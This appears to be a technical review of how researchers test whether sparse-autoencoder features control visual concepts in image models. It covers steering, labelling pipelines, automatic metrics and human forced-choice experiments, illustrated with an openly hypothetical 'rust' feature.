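# Validating Claims That an Internal Feature Controls a Visual Concept

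## What is claimed when a feature is said to control a visual concept

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. In models that recognise or generate images, much of this work concerns *features*, which are directions in the model's internal activations that researchers treat as single units of meaning. Researchers give each feature a *label*, a word or phrase such as "rust" or "evil-looking", and often claim that turning the feature up makes the named thing appear in the image. If that is true, a developer can change one property of an image, or suppress unwanted content, without retraining the model. The claim is hard to check because it concerns how an image looks, and no program can give a definitive answer about that.

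### Activations, directions and sparse autoencoders

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and turn it into an image over a series of steps. At each step, the model's network predicts the noise in the current picture, guided by the user's text prompt, and removes part of it. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu studied Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) and ran it for 28 steps. The network works on a compressed version of the picture, divided into a grid of patches, and a separate decoder turns the result into pixels.

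As the network runs, each layer produces a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every patch. In the generator FLUX.1, an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 4,096 patches with 3,072 numbers each. Each list is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and a direction in that space specifies how much to raise or lower each number relative to the others. The *linear representation hypothesis* is the idea that a high-level concept corresponds to a single direction. Most steering methods rest on this hypothesis, as *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Butt, Skierś and colleagues, 2026) points out, although the paper's own experiments count against part of it.

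A single number in the list seldom means anything by itself. It may respond to several unrelated things, and one thing may be spread over many numbers. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to rewrite the activations in more readable units. It has an encoder and a decoder:

$$s = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,s + b_{\text{dec}}$$

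Here $h$ is the activation of one patch, the matrices $W$ and offsets $b$ are learned in training, and $\sigma$ is a rule that sets most entries of the code $s$ to zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are directions $v_1, v_2, \dots, v_m$, so the second equation is a weighted sum, $\hat{h} = s_1 v_1 + s_2 v_2 + \dots + s_m v_m + b_{\text{dec}}$. Each column is a feature, and $s_i$ is how active feature $i$ is at that patch. Training makes $\hat{h}$ as close to $h$ as possible while keeping $s$ sparse. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) describes this procedure for text-to-image models. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) used an SAE for FLUX.1 with 64,000 features, of which at most 64 could be active at any patch.

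This training involves no words. The label comes afterwards, usually from the images on which the feature is most active, and it can be wrong. Accurate reconstruction also does not guarantee a useful set of features. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 150 SAEs on image generators. One of them reproduced 99.97 per cent of the variation in the activations, but only 1.5 per cent of its features were active at all in a sample of 256,000 patches.

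### Steering

To steer a model, researchers add a feature's direction to the activations while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ is the strength, and the later layers compute with $h'$ in place of $h$. Adding $\alpha v$ at every patch steers the whole image. Often the aim is narrower, say rust on a gate but not on the grass, and then a mask $M$, equal to 1 at the chosen patches and 0 elsewhere, restricts the addition:

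$$h'_p = h_p + M_p\,\alpha v$$

Researchers choose the mask in different ways. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, drew masks by hand, for instance to apply a "tiger texture" feature to a pirate's face. Xu and colleagues used a segmentation model to outline the target object in the unsteered image. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, scaled the feature's activity up or down in the patches where it was already most active. This method can strengthen a concept but cannot introduce it where the feature is inactive.

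Whether steering works depends on several settings, so a feature may seem to do nothing only because the settings were wrong. Activations differ greatly in size from model to model, so a raw value of $\alpha$ means little. Xu and colleagues instead express strength as a fraction of the typical length of an activation vector at that layer and step, so a strength of 0.15 means a push 15 per cent as long as a typical activation. They steer at every denoising step, whereas Shabalin and colleagues steered only the first five of seven because steering all of them left visible artefacts. Many generators also run the network twice per step, once with the prompt and once without it, and exaggerate the difference between the two results. When Surkov and colleagues added a feature to both runs, its effects cancelled out. Adding it to the prompted run and subtracting it from the other worked best.

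The basic unit of evidence is the *matched pair*, two images generated from the same prompt and random seed, one steered and one not. Sharing a seed gives both images the same starting noise. Otherwise they would differ in layout, lighting and much else for reasons unrelated to the feature.

A recognition model doesn't output images, so a viewer has nothing to compare. Gu and colleagues therefore pass the steered activations to a separately trained decoder that turns them back into an image. That image depends on the decoder as well as on the model under study.

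### Detecting a concept and controlling it

Two different claims can be made about a hypothetical feature labelled "rust". The *detection claim* is that the feature is active when rust is in the image. The *control claim* is that changing the feature changes the rust in the model's output. Researchers can easily gather evidence for the detection claim by running many images through the model and looking at which ones activate the feature. That evidence doesn't establish the control claim. Rust tends to occur on old metal outdoors, so a feature that is active on every rusty gate may respond more to weathered surfaces in general.

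Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, place the distinction on Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. The ladder starts with questions of association (does A occur together with B?), moves up to questions of intervention (does changing A change B?), and ends with counterfactual questions about a single case (for this input, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. For example, an automatically written description of a feature predicts when the feature is active, but is not firm evidence of its causal role. Geometric evidence has the same limit. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports an SAE whose matched directions all pointed at the right ground-truth features, but treats even that perfect score as correlational until it is followed by an intervention.

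An SAE computes a feature's activity from a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, whereas steering adds a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ to the model's activations. Neither matrix specifies how the later layers respond to that column.

In language models, a feature can respond to a concept without promoting it in the output, or promote it without responding to it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored thousands of features on how well they matched the words that activated them and on how strongly they promoted words in the output. Features rarely scored high on both. One feature was strongly active on the word "primary", but steering with it had no effect at moderate strength and made the model repeat "school" at high strength. Another promoted "hair" and its variants, though none of these were among the words that most activated it, and steering with it at a suitable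 strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. The proportions may differ in image generators, but there too, evidence that a feature detects a concept is not enough to show that it controls the concept.

### Why there is no answer key

In text, a program can settle part of a control claim, because there is no dispute about whether a word appears. Arad and colleagues list twenty words or word pieces that a feature should promote, have the steered model continue 50 short openings, and count how often the listed items appear. A model that has broken down and keeps repeating "hair" would score very well, so they discard steering strengths that produce more than three listed items per text on average, and they check fluency separately.

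"Looks rusty" is harder to measure by counting. A program can count orange-brown pixels, but the total will include terracotta pots and a clean gate at sunset. For "looks evil", it isn't clear which pixels to count. A trained rust classifier would do better, but it learns from images that people have labelled, so it only approximates human judgement and needs checking against it. Some visual concepts are easier to measure. Software can count dogs fairly well, for example. But when the label describes how a picture strikes a viewer, people have to judge the images.

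Much of the literature uses two automatic measures in place of a human viewer. One is *CLIP similarity*, a score for how well an image fits a phrase. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images, turns the image and the phrase into one vector each, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, rescaled this cosine as $2.5 \times \max(\cos, 0)$ and found that the result tracked human ratings of literal photo captions better than measures that need human-written reference captions.

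*LPIPS* is a distance between two images that is larger when they look more different. A trained network processes both images, and LPIPS is a weighted difference between the resulting activations. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) fitted the weights to human judgements drawn from a collection of 484,000, because pixel-by-pixel distance can be small even when blur has plainly changed the picture.

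CLIP scores and LPIPS both have limits. Hessel and colleagues found that automatic measures fell short on emotive captions, so they may also be unreliable for a label like "evil-looking". Gu and colleagues judged CLIP scores unreliable for fine distinctions between similar categories. LPIPS measures how much an image changed but not what changed, so adding rust to a gate can produce the same score as shifting the gate slightly to the left.

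### Four parts of a control claim

The claim that a feature controls a visual concept bundles four statements, which researchers can test separately:

1. The *target effect*, the change that the label predicts, appears in the steered image.
2. The effect grows with steering strength.
3. The effect holds across prompts and seeds.
4. Little else changes.

Whether steering appears to have an effect depends on the comparison. Xu and colleagues tested 100 target concepts in ten contexts each, scoring the target region with SigLIP 2, a CLIP-type model. Steering raised the average similarity to the target phrase in every generator and with every SAE. For each case, however, they kept the strength with the highest score, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be above zero even if the direction does nothing useful. A fairer comparison uses a *control direction*, a random or unrelated direction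 of the same size that researchers steer in the same way, again keeping the highest-scoring strength. Even random directions can change the output. In the language-model experiments of Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, they reduced the text's variety of words by about a third. A visible change after steering is therefore weak evidence until a control direction has failed to produce it.

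If the feature works as a dial, more strength should bring more rust, at least over some range. Butt and colleagues checked this on ordered attributes, such as hair that runs from straight through wavy to coily. As they increased the strength along a fixed direction, the attribute could stay as it was and then jump to the far end, because the intermediate states did not lie on that straight line. Such a feature is closer to a switch, and should be described as one in any claim of control.

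Steering that reverses the expected effect is more damaging to a claim of control. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer" in a small language model. Disclaimers appeared in 87.5 per cent of replies without steering and in none at the highest strength. At half that strength, the model sometimes wrote like a contemplative philosopher instead. Increasing the strength can also bring no benefit. In a "red dress" example from Xu and colleagues, doubling it from 0.15 to 0.30 nearly doubled the change outside the dress without making the dress match the phrase any better.

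Results from one prompt may not carry over to another. An anime-style feature that Shabalin and colleagues found in FLUX.1 had an effect on the prompt "A cartoon" but none on a prompt like "A person". *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) uses the term feature-effect consistency for how comparable a feature's effects are when researchers intervene on it in different contexts. How hard the test is depends on the prompts. Xu and colleagues include prompts that leave the target attribute open and prompts that specify a competing one. For rust, these could be "a gate" and "a gleaming new steel gate". An average over both kinds can hide the fact that a feature works only when the prompt doesn't specify a competing attribute.

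The last part of the claim, that little else changes, is in doubt because a model's directions overlap. *SwordBench* (2026) notes that concepts share the same activations, so pushing along one direction may disturb unrelated concepts. A stronger target effect also does not necessarily mean a cleaner edit. Xu and colleagues picked features for phrases such as "red dress" by matching either the whole phrase or what remains after subtracting "dress". Subtraction gave a larger average target effect with all 15 SAEs on each generator. On the generator SANA, it also increased the change outside the target region with every SAE, while on Nitro-1-PixArt it reduced that change with 14 of the 15.

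Stronger steering increases both wanted and unwanted changes, so a success rate means little without the amount of change that came with it. Yamamoto and colleagues therefore report success under a cap on the average distance between steered and unsteered images, using DreamSim, a learned measure similar in purpose to LPIPS. Under a tight cap, their method succeeded in 41 per cent of cases and an older one, Concept Sliders, in 17 per cent. Under a looser cap, the figures were 81 and 76 per cent, so most of the advantage disappeared. This kind of cap counts the rust itself as part of the change. Xu and colleagues avoid that by measuring only outside the mask, but their measure misses changes to the gate's shape.

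### The "rust" example

The numerical examples from here on use a hypothetical "rust" feature with hypothetical results. Suppose that researchers find this feature in an image generator, label it, and claim that it controls rust. They generate 1,000 matched pairs, 200 at each of five strengths. Two people then rate 100 of the 200 pairs at the highest strength.

Rust should be easiest to see at the highest strength, but *off-target changes*, which steering causes and the label does not predict, are also likely to be worst there. The 100 rated pairs provide evidence about whether rust appears, whether it does so across the sampled prompts and seeds, and, if the researchers ask the raters, what else changed. They cannot show that the effect grows with strength, because they all come from one strength. The other 900 pairs have no human ratings, so to use them the researchers must pay for more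 ratings or use a *judge*, a vision-language model that rates the images in place of a person.

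## How a feature gets its label, and how the label goes wrong

An SAE yields thousands of features, far more than researchers can study by hand, so they usually label features with a standard pipeline. They find the images that activate a feature most, show them to a person or a vision-language model, ask what the images have in common, and score the answer. The label can be wrong in several ways about what activates the feature, and it may not describe what steering the feature does.

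### From active images to a label

Ranking images takes one number per image, so researchers usually average a feature's activity over the $P$ patches:

$$S_i(I) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} s_{i,p}(I)$$

Here $s_{i,p}(I)$ is the activity of feature $i$ at patch $p$ of image $I$. The average favours concepts that fill the picture. An image of a rusty iron sheet can outrank an image of a gate with one very rusty hinge, even if the feature responds more strongly to the hinge.

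The highest-ranked images go to an *explainer*, the person or model that proposes the label. Shabalin and colleagues painted the active patches blue and prompted Gemini 2.0 Flash for one explanation that fitted all the images. They then used the same model to judge whether single images matched the explanation. A good score on this test is little evidence of what kind of thing the label names, because features from an SAE and from a rival method scored about equally, although the SAE features mostly captured objects such as hats and faces and the rival's mostly captured colours, textures and regions. The pipeline may also pick up simple traits such as colour, which for "rust" would be orange-brown.

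Daujotas (2024), in *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, also gave the explainer some evidence from steering. The SAE in this project worked on CLIP's representations of 1.4 million images, and a separate generator turned steered representations back into pictures. Gemini received the images that most activated each feature, together with a standard picture before and after steering. A human reviewer rated 63 per cent of 200 randomly sampled labels as good or great. Sampling error alone is about seven percentage points either way, but the review method raises larger doubts. Only one person rated the labels, so we don't know whether a second would agree. The reviewer also saw each label, which can shape what a person notices. The ratings therefore don't show whether anyone would have reached the label unprompted, or whether a *foil label*, a plausible but wrong one, would have been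 rated as highly. One reader of the post found a feature that seemed to respond to casual photos of trans women in nice dresses. Gemini had labelled it "Harmful stereotypes", which is a judgement of the pictures rather than a description.

### How the set-up changes the label

In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) varied the pipeline's settings on computer-generated faces, microscope slides of head and neck cancer, and satellite images. To score a label, they gave GPT-4.1 the label and up to 200 fresh images, half of which activated the feature, and asked whether each image showed the concept. They call the resulting measures *semantic label quality*. *Precision* is the share of images fitting the label that activate the feature, and *recall* is the share of activating images that fit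 the label. The *F1 score* combines the two, and random answers give an F1 of about 50 per cent.

Using 24 active images instead of one raised F1 from 48 to 61 per cent on faces, from 64 to 68 on slides and from 63 to 70 on satellite images. The best layout depended on the collection. Putting the active images in one grid and the inactive ones in another worked best for faces, probably because faces line up and are easy to compare. Sending each image separately worked better for slides and satellite images.

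The inactive images matter because they give the explainer a contrast. On faces, F1 was 62.0 per cent without any, 65.9 with randomly chosen ones and 67.2 with generated *counterfactuals*. To make a counterfactual pair, the researchers steered the representation of one image towards high and then low activity, and a diffusion model drew both versions, which in principle differ only in the concept. But on the other collections counterfactuals did worse than random images, by 8 points on slides and 4 on satellite images. Glasses can be removed from a face, but it is unclear what a picture of open water should show without the water. Even on faces the advantage depended on the explainer. When the smaller model Qwen3-VL wrote the labels, they were 2 points better with random images. Rust can be removed from a picture of a gate much as glasses can from a face, so counterfactuals should at least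 be well defined for it.

The face collection's metadata records attributes such as beards and hats, so the pipeline's labels could also be checked against known answers. They reached an average F1 of 85.2 per cent, close to the 88.2 per cent for the true names. But some were plainly wrong. The pipeline labelled "red lipstick" as "Dark/Black Lipstick" and "dark hair" as "Visible natural hair (no head coverings)". Features that an SAE had found without guidance from these attributes were harder to name. Of 512 such features on the face collection, 281 scored below 75 per cent with both random images and counterfactuals.

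### Naming a co-occurring object

A label can score well because it names something that usually appears alongside the true concept. Meissen and colleagues work out by how much. Let $\varphi$ be the F1 score of the feature as a detector of the true concept, and let $c$ be the share of images with the true concept that also fit the wrong label, and the reverse. If the feature's errors are unrelated to this overlap, the wrong label scores about

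$$\text{F1} \approx c\,\varphi$$

If the "rust" feature really follows weathered metal, with $\varphi = 0.95$ and $c = 0.9$, the label "rust" scores about 0.86. A feature that follows rust imperfectly could get the same score. More images of the same kind won't distinguish the two cases. The test must include images that show one concept without the other, such as weathered aluminium and fresh rust on a new nail.

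Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, avoided the problem by labelling features without photographs. They used Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B, vision-language models in which a vision encoder turns the picture into activations for a language model. They gave the encoder a plain white image, added one SAE feature's direction at every patch, and asked the language model to describe the "highlighted element". This takes one model run per feature and no image collection. For one feature, the top images produced the label "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering produced a description of thin, intertwining branches with small, dark berries.

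They scored labels in four ways:

- *Overlap*: a segmentation model outlines whatever the label describes in the feature's most active test images. The score is the area shared by this outline and the feature's active patches, divided by the total area that either covers.
- *CLIP score*: the similarity between the label and the active regions of those images.
- *Synthetic activation*: an image generator draws pictures from the label, and the score is how strongly they activate the feature.
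- *AUROC*: the probability that one of these generated pictures activates the feature more than a random test image does. A useless label gives 0.5.

A language model can describe an object even when shown a blank image. Without any steering, the largest Gemma 3 model described the white image as a stylised bird in flight, though two smaller versions correctly called it blank. Steering labels therefore need to be compared with labels from control directions. The supplement to *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* reports this comparison for 1,000 features of Gemma 3's encoder. The controls were random directions of matched size and the directions of other features chosen at random. The top-image labels in this comparison came from images with the inactive patches masked out.

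| Source of the label | Overlap | AUROC | Synthetic activation | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.204 | 0.691 | 0.353 | 0.186 |
| Top images | 0.206 | 0.740 | 0.365 | 0.190 |
| Top images and steering | 0.209 | 0.806 | 0.518 | 0.193 |
| Random direction | 0.149 | 0.439 | 0.008 | 0.179 |
| Another feature's direction | 0.138 | 0.448 | 0.008 | 0.161 |

The synthetic activation of the control labels is close to zero, so the steering labels do carry information about the particular feature. The CLIP score separates control labels from steering labels much less well. A label from a random direction scores 0.179 and one from the right direction scores 0.186, so anyone relying on CLIP scores alone could easily miss the difference.

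The best labels generally came from a hybrid method that showed the explainer a feature's top images while steering with that feature. Across all the features in the middle layer of each encoder, labels from steering alone roughly matched top-image labels on overlap but scored lower on most of the other measures. On InternVL3, for example, steering alone had an AUROC of 0.655, against 0.768 for top images with masks and 0.775 for top images with a heatmap over the active patches. Larger language models wrote better steering labels. Top-image labels tended to score higher when the steering label for the same feature had a similar meaning, so agreement between the two methods is also useful for judging a label.

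Steering labels do better on features that respond to backgrounds. Ferrando and colleagues took the 300 features with the largest gap in overlap score between steering and top-image labels, and had Gemma 3 sort the labels into "background", "animal" and "other". Many of these features responded to backgrounds. Top-image labels made with heatmaps named an animal in 47.7 per cent of cases for Gemma 3 and 41.7 per cent for InternVL3, while steering labels never did. Because the researchers chose features on which the methods disagreed, these figures are not error rates for features in general. Masking the inactive patches reduced the rates to 7.7 and 6.3 per cent, which suggests that much of the error comes from showing the explainer the rest of the picture. The hybrid with heatmaps still named animals in about 39 per cent of cases, so adding steering did little to correct the error while the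 animals remained visible.

All four scores measure how well a label predicts what activates the feature. A steering label that perfectly described the effect of steering would score badly if the feature responded to something else. The experiment therefore shows that an intervention can improve labels for a detection claim, but it doesn't test whether the feature controls anything in an image generator.

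### Naming too broadly or too narrowly

Human raters often see only the images that activate a feature most and judge whether the label fits them. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that this measures only recall. Raters never see images that fit the label but don't activate the feature, so they can't tell when a label is too broad.

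In a hypothetical set of 10,000 photographs, 200 activate the "rust" feature. Rust appears in 150 of these and in 50 others. Metal appears in all 200 and in 1,800 others. The label "metal" therefore has a recall of 100 per cent and "rust" only 75 per cent, so raters who see only the photographs that activate the feature will prefer "metal", even though 90 per cent of the photographs containing metal do not activate it.

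Oikarinen and colleagues instead use the correlation between activity and label over all $N$ images:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{(a_j-\mu_a)(c_j-\mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

Here $a_j$ is how active the unit is on image $j$, $c_j$ records whether the labelled concept is present in that image, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations. In the example, treating activity as either on or off gives "rust" a score of 0.74 and "metal" a score of 0.29, which reverses their ranking.

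Computing this in full, with three raters for every image in the collection, would cost about $600 for each pair of neuron and label. Most images neither contain the concept nor activate the neuron much, so the researchers sampled more often from images for which SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, predicted a large product in the formula. They then weighted the results to correct for the biased sampling. This cut the number of images needed by a factor of about 30.

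They saved another factor of about five in how they combined ratings. Crowd workers gave the wrong answer about 13 per cent of the time, which is a serious problem for rare concepts. If 1 per cent of images contain rust and two independent raters both report it, the probability that it is really there is

$$\frac{0.87^2 \times 0.01}{0.87^2 \times 0.01 + 0.13^2 \times 0.99} \approx 0.31$$

A majority vote would record rust as certain. The researchers used this kind of calculation but replaced the flat 1 per cent with SigLIP's estimate for each image. The final design used two raters on each of 90 images, at a cost of $0.72 per neuron-label pair. For the study's 1,000 pairs, the estimated cost fell from $108,000 to $720.

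The study compared five labelling methods on individual neurons in two image classifiers. The best method, Linear Explanations, averaged a correlation of only 0.19. It fits its labels to the whole range of a neuron's activity, whereas two methods that used large language models relied mainly on the strongest activations and often produced labels that were too specific. Linear Explanations also used SigLIP, which might have given it an advantage, but it still ranked first when the researchers left SigLIP out of the step that combined the ratings.

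An example from Meissen and colleagues shows how a label becomes too narrow. For the known attribute "mouth open", the explainer produced the label "Wide open mouth (shouting/screaming expression)". The images that activated the feature most presumably showed the widest mouths.

People may not object to a label that is too broad, even when they are asked about precision. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) had 100 participants rate labels for neurons in a network that tells bird species apart. One method often produced the label "bird", which is nearly useless for such a network. Its labels scored 3.8 out of 5 for matching the active regions, higher than the 3.3 for labels that could name species and colours. But they scored lower on relevance to the task, at 2.6 against 4.3. Similarly, a rater asked only whether "metal" fits a set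 of rusty gates will say yes.

### Choosing from a fixed vocabulary

Many labelling methods choose from a fixed list of words, and if the right word is missing, they return a related one. La Rosa and Gilpin found a neuron that appeared to respond to shops or shop windows, but the annotated image collection had no such category, so the method returned "trade name" and similar terms. When they added the missing concepts, the new label overlapped better with the neuron's activity. They also tested a bird network on images of everyday scenes, because its own images had no suitable annotations, and some of its neurons were given the absurd label "pool table".

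A fixed list of labels can work as well as free description, depending on whether it covers the concepts that the model uses. Linear Explanations, the best method in the crowdsourced study, draws on a fixed list. Methods tied to Broden, an older annotated collection, did poorly in the same project's automated comparison, probably because Broden lacks the animal species that the networks had learned. Many lists include "rust", but few include "flaking paint over rust", so a feature for flaking paint over rust would probably be labeled "rust".

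### Reading only the strongest activations

The images that activate a feature most can be unrepresentative. In the slides that Meissen and colleagues used, a feature for weak tissue staining could be most active on empty slides, which have little staining but would mislead anyone trying to name the feature. On slides and satellite images, the best labels came from sampling active images above the 40th or 50th percentile of activity. Sampling only the most extreme ones lowered F1 by about 6 points. On the computer-generated faces, which contain few such oddities, a cut-off at the 80th percentile worked best.

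One label may also fail to cover a feature's whole range of activity. La Rosa and Gilpin divide each neuron's activity into five bands and label each band separately. In the bird network, the lower bands tended to match general things such as water and sky, while the higher bands tended to match more specific concepts. If the "rust" feature behaved like this, its top images might show corroded iron, while anything brown and rough might activate it moderately. A label based on the top images would then be wrong for most of the images that activate the feature.

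Steering has a similar problem because researchers choose its strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue that a label based on the most active contexts may describe only one part of a direction's range. Their "AI self-disclaimer" feature had a counterpart in another language model, Gemma 2. Steering against this counterpart at a moderate strength replaced the disclaimer with fluent text in a collective "we" voice, which one would not expect from the label.

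### Labels for what steering does

Even a perfect description of what activates a feature can fail to describe what steering it does, as the "primary" feature in a language model showed. Arad and colleagues measured the difference by giving each feature two scores. Both use their list of twenty words for the feature, which are the ones its direction would promote most if it fed straight into the model's output. The *input score* is the share of the feature's most activating words that appear on this list. For the *output score*, they steer strongly on the neutral opening "In my experience," and look at the best-placed word on the list:

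$$S_{\text{out}} = \Delta\left[\left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p\right]$$

Here $r$ is the word's rank among the model's predictions, $p$ is its probability, $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $\Delta$ is the change from the unsteered to the steered model.

Input scores were high in the first half of the network and output scores in the last third. About 60 per cent of features had an output score below 0.01, and discarding them clearly improved steering. With a threshold of 0.9, the average number of listed words per text roughly doubled, from 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4. Removing the same number of features at random did not help. The words that activated a feature gave little indication of whether it would steer well.

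An image generator has no list of output words, so this score doesn't carry over directly. A near equivalent exists for CLIP, which matches images to phrases. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) steered features in CLIP's image encoder and recorded how the probabilities of 5,000 words changed. Their steerability measure is near 1 when all the probability moves to a single word and near $1/n$ when it spreads evenly over $n$ words. Of 12,000 features in one late layer, 1,322 scored above 0.10. Some of the others barely changed the probabilities, and some spread the change over hundreds or thousands of words. A low score may mean the feature does little, works only together with others, or has an effect that no word in the vocabulary describes. A high score doesn't confirm the label either, because the effect may be concentrated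 on a different concept.

In image generators, the images that activate a feature and the effect of steering it seem to match fairly often. Shabalin and colleagues found that steering FLUX.1 with a suitable prompt often produced an effect related to the images that activated the feature. In Daujotas's project, a person judged that 88 per cent of 200 steered pictures clearly showed the intended change. Neither result measures how often a label based on activating images correctly predicts the effect of steering, as judged by someone who doesn't know the label.

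Image researchers therefore need two descriptions of each feature. The first is based on the images that activate the feature and supports the detection claim. The second should be based on matched pairs and written by people or a model that haven't seen the first description. Only the second bears on the control claim. For the "rust" feature, the active images might suggest "rust on old metal", while the matched pairs show every surface, including the grass, turning brown and rough. Giving the explainer both kinds of evidence at once, as Daujotas's pipeline did, can produce better labels, but a single label can hide a difference between what activates the feature and what the feature changes.

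## Psychophysical tests of whether people can predict a feature's response

People often accept a label that is too broad, so asking them whether a label looks right is a weak test. Asking them to predict how a feature will respond to a new image is a stronger test, because researchers can check the prediction against the feature's actual activity. The methods come from *psychophysics*, the branch of psychology that measures perception by showing people controlled stimuli and recording simple choices, such as which of two lights looks brighter.

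People can also predict correctly by luck or from general knowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore defines the utility of an explanation as a difference:

$$U = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{with explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

The second term has proved harder to measure than the first.

### Choosing between two images

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, introduced the task that most later studies use. The study tested units of the image classifier GoogLeNet, where a *unit* is one channel of a layer, averaged over the whole picture. On one side of the screen, participants saw nine images that strongly activated the unit, and on the other side, nine that activated it least. Between them were two new photographs, one from each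 extreme. Participants chose the one they thought also activated the unit strongly, and rated their confidence from 1 to 3. The task is a *forced choice*, meaning that participants must pick one of the given options, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

The researchers tested whether *feature visualisations* help people. These are synthetic images, usually made by starting with noise and adjusting it to activate the unit as strongly as possible. With synthetic images as references, ten participants chose correctly 82 per cent of the time. They reached 92 per cent with ordinary photographs, which the researchers included only as a baseline, and close to 50 per cent with no reference images. In a second experiment with 23 people, experts on such networks did no better than lay participants.

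These accuracies are close to the best that people can do, because the two new photographs came from opposite extremes. The researchers were often surprised that participants had found the right image and could not say how they did it. Three participants said the weakly activating images were important to their choices.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the task to compare nine models. They collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from over 1,900 online participants, and 76,000 of the responses passed quality checks. At least 30 people judged each unit. With photographs as references, accuracy was about 80 per cent for every model, and it was no higher for larger models or those trained on more data.

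The researchers then made the task harder for two of the models. They kept the same reference images but drew the new photographs from less extreme points in the unit's range, starting with the 99th percentile of activity. Even this small change reduced accuracy sharply, and with synthetic references it fell almost to 50 per cent. The units people understood best in the easy version were not reliably the ones they understood best in the hard version. For the "rust" feature, people could score high on the easy task just by matching one heavily corroded object to another, without being able to predict the feature's response to a lightly stained pipe.

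### Hiding part of an image

A unit that responds to dogs' eyes will have top images full of dogs' faces, so a participant who thinks it responds to faces will usually still choose the image that activates it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task to separate such cases. They made two copies of a strongly activating photograph and covered a different part of each with a square patch. They placed one patch where it reduced the unit's activity most and the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more, which they could do reliably only if they knew which part of the photograph drove the unit's response.

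The researchers recruited 323 people online and analysed answers from 50 in each of five conditions. People were right 60 per cent of the time without any reference images and 67 per cent with synthetic images. With photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except the important patch, they were right 66 or 67 per cent of the time. The experiment therefore found no advantage for synthetic images over photographs, although supporters of synthetic images had argued that these isolate the cause of a unit's response, whereas photographs also contain things that merely occur alongside it.

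It also showed why 50 per cent can be the wrong baseline. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered gave 63 per cent correct, as did always choosing the copy whose patch covered the plainer region, though neither rule uses any information about the unit. Reference images of any kind therefore improved on these rules by only about four percentage points.

Synthetic images can also mislead. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, added a small circuit to GoogLeNet that distinguished photographs from synthetic images and passed on different signals for each. This let them make a unit's visualisation show any image they chose, including the Mona Lisa, while the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. Few developers would tamper with a model like this, so the researchers' result on an unaltered network matters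 more. In the first two thirds of GoogLeNet's layers, the activations for a visualisation of a class such as "cat" differed from those for cat photographs about as much as the activations for photographs of other classes did. The researchers recommend using feature visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it.

### The process of elimination

Two-image tasks with photographs have another problem. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the task on two models from the 2023 comparison, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. They kept the weakly activating reference images but replaced the strongly activating ones with images from the middle of the ranking, around rank 25,000 of 50,000, which carry almost no information about what activates the unit. If the task measured only how well people understood the unit, participants should have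 scored at chance, 50 per cent.

Participants scored 60.0 per cent on ResNet-50 (62 people, 2,480 trials) and 53.6 per cent on ViT-B/32 (46 people, 1,840 trials). The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 58.1 to 62.0 and 51.3 to 55.9, both exclude 50 per cent.

Colin and colleagues attribute this to elimination. Suppose the images that activate the "rust" feature least all show food, and the two new photographs show a rusty gate and a bowl of pasta. A participant can reject the pasta because it resembles the weakly activating images, and so choose the gate correctly without knowing whether the feature responds to rust, metal or outdoor scenes. Borowski and colleagues' no-reference condition could not reveal this shortcut because it also removed the weakly activating images.

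The shortcut helps more with some models than with others, which makes comparisons between them unreliable. The 2023 study reported about 83 per cent for ResNet-50 and 80 per cent for ViT-B/32. However, ResNet-50 scored 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 scored about 26 points above its own, so the ranking reverses when baselines are subtracted.

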